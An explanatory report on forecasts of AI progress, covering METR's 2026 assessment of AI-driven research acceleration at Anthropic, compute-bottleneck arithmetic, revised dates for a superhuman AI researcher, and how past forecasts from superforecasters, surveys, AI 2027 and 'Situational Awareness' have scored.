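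These inputs are uncertain. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own coding uplift from AI at a factor of about 4, while a METR study had measured a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

Revenue is the third anchor. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. For Kokotajlo, all three anchors gave similar dates. The project found this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because one person chose the key numbers for all three.

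| Forecaster | AC median, start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10–90% range, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 – April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 – October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 – January 2050 |

The medians moved earlier twice in eight months, but before that they had moved later. The December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In November 2026, new evidence cast doubt on that assumption.

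The August version also assigned a lower probability to very fast takeoffs, because it included the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how AI speeds up AI research within an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, between 12 August and 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

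METR controlled its methods and conclusions but relied on evidence from Anthropic, which could turn down individual requests and redact anything that was not already public. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can inspect only the evidence from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

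That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

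METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

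In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, respondents reported working about 12 times faster on average with the best internal model. METR gave these answers little weight. People can work faster without producing more useful research, for example if they set up ten experiments in an afternoon and find that none was worth running.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". The article adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

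### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. So the public has METR's view that no bottleneck is in sight, but not the analysis behind it. Anthropic said the redactions would keep other developers from learning how to go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

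Bot Mutiny lists other problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

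Anthropic itself had been more reserved in public. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

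METR had raised a similar concern in the spring. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR argued that the company's staff survey was weak evidence and that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation (METR 2026). It still agreed at the time that the risk was very low.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation for METR's result in a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents for that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, so METR may have measured the same improvement in training methods reaching Anthropic a year late.

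Results from Epoch AI fit this account. It tested several curves against four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them. Separate straight lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models fit those three best, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast.

A single jump could also explain the timing of Anthropic's acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a new family of models, scored well above the company's previous trend. METR concluded from the scores of later, unreleased models that the trend itself had changed. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. Most of the acceleration remains even on this reading.

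METR's team had an advantage over these critics because it saw data on each kind of training, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. It accepted that factors other than AI were important at first, so its account is partly compatible with nostalgebraist's. The two accounts differ on what is sustaining the pace now, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

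Public evidence therefore reasonably supports a speed-up on checkable tasks at Anthropic, to between 1.4 and 2 times the old rate. The 80% share is a judgement that outsiders have to take largely on trust. Neither figure is much of a guide to open-ended work, which AECI barely measures.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has really come close to doubling the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that training compute has not grown any faster than before, so better algorithms and data must account for the whole acceleration.

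Ho and colleagues estimated a yearly gain of 0.55 units, with 0.25 from training compute and 0.30 from algorithms and data. If compute still adds 0.25, algorithms and data would have to add 0.85 to double the total to 1.10, which is 2.8 times their old rate. Cotra estimates that this multiple is 2.5 to 3.

Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, speeding up algorithmic progress 2.8-fold with the same compute takes 2.8², or about 8 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress uses up good ideas faster, so labour has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses about 10 times, close to the 12 in Anthropic's emoji polls. But the polls are poor evidence, and a different formula would give a very different number.

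Suppose human work accounts for 80% of the time in research, compute for 20%, and neither can replace the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI alone has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. By the same arithmetic as before, this means algorithmic progress has to be 2.3 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, researchers then need to be only 3.4 times as fast. To double algorithmic progress again, to 4.6 times the old rate, they would have to be 46 times as fast, because 4.6 is close to the ceiling of 5 set by compute's share of the time.

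The same observed speed-up is therefore consistent with a loop that keeps going and with one that is about to stall. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion. A doubling rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks, including the equal-stages version with its ceiling of 2, but the bottleneck could still appear a little later. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", but takes the report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner.

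### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast dates five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues combined the doubling with AI's 80% share to get a factor of 1.7. This is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range (1.3) and 2.4 at the high end (3). It gives 1.3 for the figure METR found with every developer's models (1.4).

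In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speedup, between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in September.

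Everyone on the project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Kokotajlo previously gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The project's members also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They used several simpler methods in addition to their full model.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
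| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, assuming better software alone can sustain a runaway | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

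The first July date becomes September when the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs. In the fourth row, the date is December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI made no meaningful difference a year earlier and caused all of the speed-up since then. Several of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates would be too late if the feedback loop is strong.

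The dates agree closely, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on Anthropic's internal figures, METR's estimate or both. If Anthropic's staff overrate their tools, or if AI accounts for 40% of the speed-up rather than 80%, the dates in several rows all move later.

The forecast in the last row uses only the simulations that match the 1.7, discarding more than 96 out of every 100. This treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose METR was five times as likely to report this figure if the true factor was at least 1.7 as it was otherwise. Bayes' rule would then raise the chance that the factor was at least 1.7 from 4% to only 17%. A forecaster who trusted the August model should therefore have remained doubtful about METR's figure, and one who no longer trusted the model had little reason to rely on its few remaining simulations. Lifland and colleagues looked for what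 had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

They found that the date moves later when the simulations must also match their estimate for May 2026, a factor of 1.2. This is because the fast simulations tend to show AI's contribution growing from 1.2 to 1.7 in less than six months.

### A different picture at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

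AI can write most of the code without speeding up research by much, as Amdahl's law would suggest. If every code change took the same time, and AI handled 12% of them instantly but gave no help with the 88% that people steer, the work would go only 1.14 times as fast. The true gain in coding must be higher, because steering AI takes less time than writing the code. But much of that gain could be lost if researchers then have to wait for experiments.

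Six weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The phrase covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a looser idea than an AI improving itself. A company can also release models more often without its capability index rising any faster. The October finding deserves more weight than the November one because it came from measurements rather than an interview. But the effect could have grown in between, given how quickly it seems to have grown at Anthropic.

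The two companies may also differ. Anthropic's coding tools could be better or more widely used, or more of its acceleration could come from training methods than METR thought. One company's figure of 2 is a poor basis for forecasting the whole industry. But the date when the first company reaches a milestone depends more on the fastest company than on the average.

In November, the wider debate moved towards earlier dates, without reaching agreement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

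The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded after METR's report, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median is 13 years later than the AI Futures Project's date for SAR, partly because full automation requires much more than superhuman AI research.

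### Whether progress will run away

The claim that progress will not run away has held up so far, but only in a weaker form. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 fit a straight line that is steeper than before. If progress were running away, the line would keep getting steeper, and a year of noisy scores can't show whether that is happening.

The line is straight, but what drives it may have changed. If AI's contribution grew from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November while the overall pace stayed near 2, the contribution of everything else must have shrunk from about 1.7 to 1.2. That leaves little room for it to shrink further, so if AI's contribution keeps growing, the overall pace would have to rise too. If AI's contribution levels off because compute runs short or good ideas get harder to find, progress could stay at about twice the old rate for years.

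Even without a runaway, that second outcome would leave a cautious projection based on the pace of 2024 and 2025 four years behind by the end of 2030. Four years at twice that pace would bring eight years' worth of progress, so the leading company would be where the old trend would have put it at the end of 2034.

Formal safeguards already depend on these uncertain numbers. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra believes it already has. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, so people reading the same evidence could reasonably disagree about whether the company has met the threshold.

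Erdil, among the most sceptical of a runaway of the forecasters with recent dates, gives one a 20% chance before 2029. If he is right, the chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a runaway is at most 80%. On the AI Futures Project's dates it would be far lower, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. "No runaway" is still a reasonable central guess for a planner who gives weight to DeepMind's measurements and to the limits on compute, but it is no longer safe to take it for granted.

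In the most aggressive of these forecasts, half of the simulations that match METR's figure reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. If AI still can't run the most important parts of model training by the end of that year, the sceptics' argument about bottlenecks will look much stronger.

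## How past forecasts have scored

Many older forecasts about AI can now be scored, though it is too early to score those for 2027 or 2030. The older forecasts cover test scores, time horizons, company revenue and politics, and the people who made them range from superforecasters to readers of a newsletter.

### What a good score requires

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Good calibration alone doesn't take much skill. Suppose 30 of 100 possible events happen, and a forecaster who knows only this average gives each one a 30% chance. The calibration is perfect, and the Brier score (the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better) is 0.21. A second forecaster gives 60% to 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 happen. The second forecaster is equally well calibrated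 but scores 0.15.

The second forecaster has better resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a test of language models, the instructions to the models list calibration and resolution as the two key components of the Brier score. The full breakdown has a third term:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + f(1 − f)

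Here f is the share of events that happened. The last term depends only on the questions. It is 0.21 when 30% of the events happen and 0.09 when 10% do, so a low score may mean only that the questions were easy.

A forecast is sharper the closer its probability is to 0% or 100%, or the narrower its range. Anyone can check sharpness before the outcome is known, but a sharp forecast can be badly wrong.

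For ranges, the equivalent of calibration is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of the outcomes should land in them. Very wide ranges would catch nearly everything, so a fair score also has to charge for width:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the range

Here α is the share of outcomes that the forecaster expects to fall outside the range. For a 60% range, α is 0.4, so each unit by which the outcome misses the range adds the same penalty as five units of width. One outcome is never enough to judge coverage. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave twenty independent 60% ranges, anywhere from 8 to 16 outcomes could easily fall inside them.

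### Three risk levels

The newsletter readers took part in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Some of the questions were about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 30% that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and 65% that it would raise its rating for model autonomy from low to medium. All three happened, according to Epoch AI, so the Brier score is

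(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²)/3 = 0.2575

This score is slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by always saying 50%. Most of the score comes from the 30% forecast, which contributes 0.49 of the 0.7725 in the numerator.

The result is only weak evidence of poor calibration. If the three probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, all three events would have happened about 12% of the time. The events probably weren't independent, because a single strong model could raise several ratings at once, which makes it more likely that all three would happen.

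The score is fragile, and a fourth question could have moved it in either direction. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question could not be resolved. A "no" would have lowered the average to 0.233, which is better than always saying 50%, while a "yes" would have raised it to 0.283.

The forecasters' reasoning about biological and chemical weapons is more informative than the score. Many argued that models would struggle to devise new threats, and Epoch AI agrees in its analysis. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and forecasters had not expected models to do this.

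### Test scores

In the early 2020s, forecasters badly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions on 172 questions about threats to humanity. The outcomes of 38 of those questions are now known. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to results that AI later achieved.

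| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, 2.3% earns a Brier score of 0.95 and 8.6% earns 0.84, where the worst possible score is 1.

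The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so their low AI forecasts didn't come from a general habit of underrating technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected direct air capture to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide as it did. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields, so they weren't weaker forecasters in general.

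Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made the group slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Even so, a panel needs a good reason to depart from a trend line, and the panellists' reasons for doing so in this tournament didn't make their forecasts more accurate.

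Forecasting contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 had similar results, with scores on MATH landing far above most of the range that forecasters thought likely. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt's own forecasts and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters recruited through the company Hypermind were furthest off. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters did not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead ranks experts below other forecasters. Both reviews agree that people guessed too low.

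By 2025 the picture had changed. These are the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts for the end of that year:

| Benchmark | Best score at time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; human experts' reference score is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real programs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
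| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after that announcement, so their success on FrontierMath is less impressive than it would have been if the starting score had still been 2%.

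Epoch AI judged the median forecasts to be fairly close on every benchmark except Cybench, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. It made that judgement when the OSWorld result stood at 66.3%, and a later correction to 72.6% raised the error from about 6 points to 13. The SWE-bench error was also large relative to the expected gain. Forecasters expected the score to rise 16 points from 71.7%, but it rose 9.

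Forecasters' stated reasons help explain why these two errors went in opposite directions. They expected that companies would tune their models to SWE-bench, which Anthropic often puts first in its announcements, and that scores would climb quickly towards the maximum. On Cybench, many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores because those might suggest their models were dangerous. Forecasters also tended to call Cybench hard without extrapolating the existing trend.

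Some of the outcomes are uncertain too. The final RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought other models might have scored higher if tested. If so, the forecast was too low rather than almost exact.

Extending a trend has also worked fairly well, though the forecasts have tended to be too low. For example, Ho and colleagues extended a trend line from September 2024, and it came out slightly low. They deliberately chose a hard starting date, but a backtest is still easier to pass than a real forecast because its designers already know what happened.

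In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would be 169 at the end of the year. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast almost exactly continued the trend. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, 5 points above her forecast. That gap is about four months of progress at the old rate, but Epoch AI rebuilt the index during the year, so the forecast and the result may not be strictly comparable.

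### Time horizons

In the same post, Cotra forecast that the best model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra chose a higher figure because progress might have sped up.

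Cotra gave up on this forecast on 5 March, after METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. One more doubling would bring it to 24 hours, with ten months of the year left. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

The January forecast now looks somewhat better. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, or 40 hours, which is 1.7 times the January median, at the upper end of the January range, and less than half the March guess. Neither forecast can be given a final score yet, because a newer model could still do much better before 31 December and METR changed its tasks in November. But rising from 5 hours to more than 100 in 13 months would require a doubling every three months, faster than any trend METR has published. Cotra moved to the higher forecast in March after an estimate that was itself very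 uncertain.

The interval score can be used to compare the January range with a vaguer one. Width is measured here in doublings because time horizons grow exponentially. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 doublings wide, and a range of 10 to 100 hours would be 3.3.

| Horizon at the end of 2026 | Score for 15–40 hours | Score for 10–100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 100 hours | 8.0 | 3.3 |

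Lower is better, so the sharper forecast wins if the year ends at 40 hours and loses heavily if it ends at 100.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the expert panel LEAP forecast the same measure at 80% reliability, predicting the longest horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reported medians of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, from a starting value of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Counted in doublings, the increase from 1.5 hours was nearly nine-tenths of the growth that experts expected by the end of the year.

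The experts' median forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, close to the long-run trend since 2019. If it instead doubled every four months from its May level, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year. The experts' forecast that it would reach eight hours in 2030 looks just as slow. Superforecasters predicted 2028 and the public 2037.

Panellists also had a poor starting value. METR's published record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but METR had not yet published a measurement for Mythos Preview, which the AI Futures Project dates to 7 April, with use inside Anthropic from 24 February. Someone who followed the news closely could have guessed that 1.5 hours was already out of date.

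### Ten tasks for one year

Cotra's January post also includes forecasts that don't depend on any benchmark. It lists five tasks that Cotra thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how these forecasts stood in mid-August.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
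|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film: on track | Make a film of festival quality: not done, but possible by December |
| Making games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not done |
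| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |

If four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones count as done in December, the Brier score will be 0.16, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect from forecasts of 80% and 20%. Cotra nevertheless judged that AI was reaching the tasks 30–50% faster than the January post had implied. Both can be true because the score depends only on whether a task is done by December, so a task completed in May counts the same as one completed in November.

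The mathematics task shows how a seemingly clear question can become a matter of opinion. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and counted the forecast as beaten in spirit, though someone judging by the exact wording might have disagreed.

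### Revenue and public concern

The largest error in the AI Digest survey was on revenue. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. These forecasters expected fast progress, and half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

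The survey gave respondents a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the actual end-of-year figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of $22 billion, so the old starting value accounts for about half of the error, measured as a ratio. The other half arose because respondents underestimated growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

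Cotra made the same mistake, predicting $17 billion. She was also somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark, but still finished third in the survey. She noted that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating AI's practical value.

Forecasters overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technological progress as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 0.6%. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses or safety fears to cause a surge of concern, which did not happen. The question measures concern about AI only roughly, because a person can worry a good deal about AI and still name the cost of living as the biggest problem.

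### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027* contains dozens of dated claims, so its writers grade it by pace, or how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The rise took six months instead of two, which is a pace of about one-third.

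The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

The headline figure depends on how the graders average. Of the 15 numerical predictions, 7 were about computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. Averaging over all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this gave between 58% and 66%. That choice is sensible, since the main uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, but the graders could also have defended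 a figure of 80%.

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the project's published curve, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 had only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what they were told.

The writers used the measured pace to recalculate the story's dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, 21 months becomes 32, so the events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for this it put the events between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

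In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% and used 75% for its calculations. The rise from 65% to 75% isn't a reliable measure of acceleration, because the graders had changed the set of predictions they scored. They had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly, and had split one estimate of AI's effect on research speed into separate estimates for public and internal models.

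The scenario's prediction of that effect was among its weakest, mainly because the writers started from too high a value. When they published, METR had not yet released its finding that AI tools slowed some programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that AI's help had grown a good deal during 2025 and that the grade was arguably too harsh. The error should still count, because a government that used the scenario in 2025 would have relied on the same wrong starting value.

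The scenario's claims about technology held up better than its claims about politics and competition. The project found the early-2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the next section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power, but no evidence of this had emerged by August. The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the actual gap at the start of 2026 was at most two months. Its worst numerical error was about public attention to AI, the same mistake the AI Digest forecasters made.

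### "Situational Awareness"

Grades are similarly split for "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It predicts AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China.

Delisle (2025) checked the numbers in Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* against public data after one year, in an audit with the same title. The numbers mostly held up, though Delisle warned that such estimates are noisy. *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026) found investment and algorithms ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions, benchmark scores roughly in line with them, and the response of governments behind. Aschenbrenner had also missed the success of openly available models and the ability of Chinese companies to innovate on their own.

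That scorecard marks revenue as a miss, because the best available figure was $60 billion a year and Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion by mid-2026. But the deadline was still three months away. If revenue had kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would have reached almost $90 billion by then, a small shortfall for a two-year forecast.

By May, Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, had counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that came true and eight about political economy that failed. Dubach argues that a vivid story with dates can forecast things that follow regular trends, such as investment totals, but fails for elections and government decisions. The graders don't fully agree about politics, since the March scorecard rated most of the essay's specific claims about competition with China as right. Graders have to choose which sentences in a 165-page essay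 count as predictions, and they can choose differently.

### Who erred, and in which direction

General panels and superforecasters have usually underestimated what AI can do. In 2022 superforecasters were much further off than experts, but by 2026 they had caught up. On LEAP's time-horizon questions, the median superforecaster expected slightly faster progress than the median expert, though probably still too slow.

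People who follow AI closely and expect fast progress have forecast test scores better than the panels have, though they have sometimes predicted too much progress and sometimes too little. *AI 2027* described faster progress than occurred. But three months after the scenario's team graded it in August, METR's estimate of AI research acceleration at Anthropic was above almost every run of the team's own model. Actual progress has so far fallen between the panels' forecasts and the scenario, and in 2026 it moved closer to the scenario.

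How easily a computer can check the work also seems to matter. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, one forecaster admits underestimating this effect. The forecaster had expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, and now estimates around 20 times.

The people who were best at forecasting technology tended to predict more public concern and faster government action than there was. Even where the technology arrived roughly on schedule, the government response they expected came late or not at all. This matters for the last part of the cautiously optimistic projection, that institutions will have time to adapt.

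Out-of-date starting values repeatedly distorted forecasts, including those on the revenue and LEAP questions. Some early answers on SWE-bench started from 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%. At a four-month doubling time, a starting value that is four months old makes a forecast half what it should be, even if the growth rate is right. Checking the date of the latest figure is an easy way to improve a forecast.

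### Why the record is thin

These errors all come from a period of about five years, and many of them have the same cause. If the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four outcomes happening. It is much more likely that one mistake, about how quickly language models would improve, affected all four forecasts.

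Related questions, like forecasters who make the same mistakes, add little information. If errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.5, four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth fewer than two. Identifying who forecasts well therefore requires results from more years, with different surprises, since adding benchmarks to a survey for the same year helps little.

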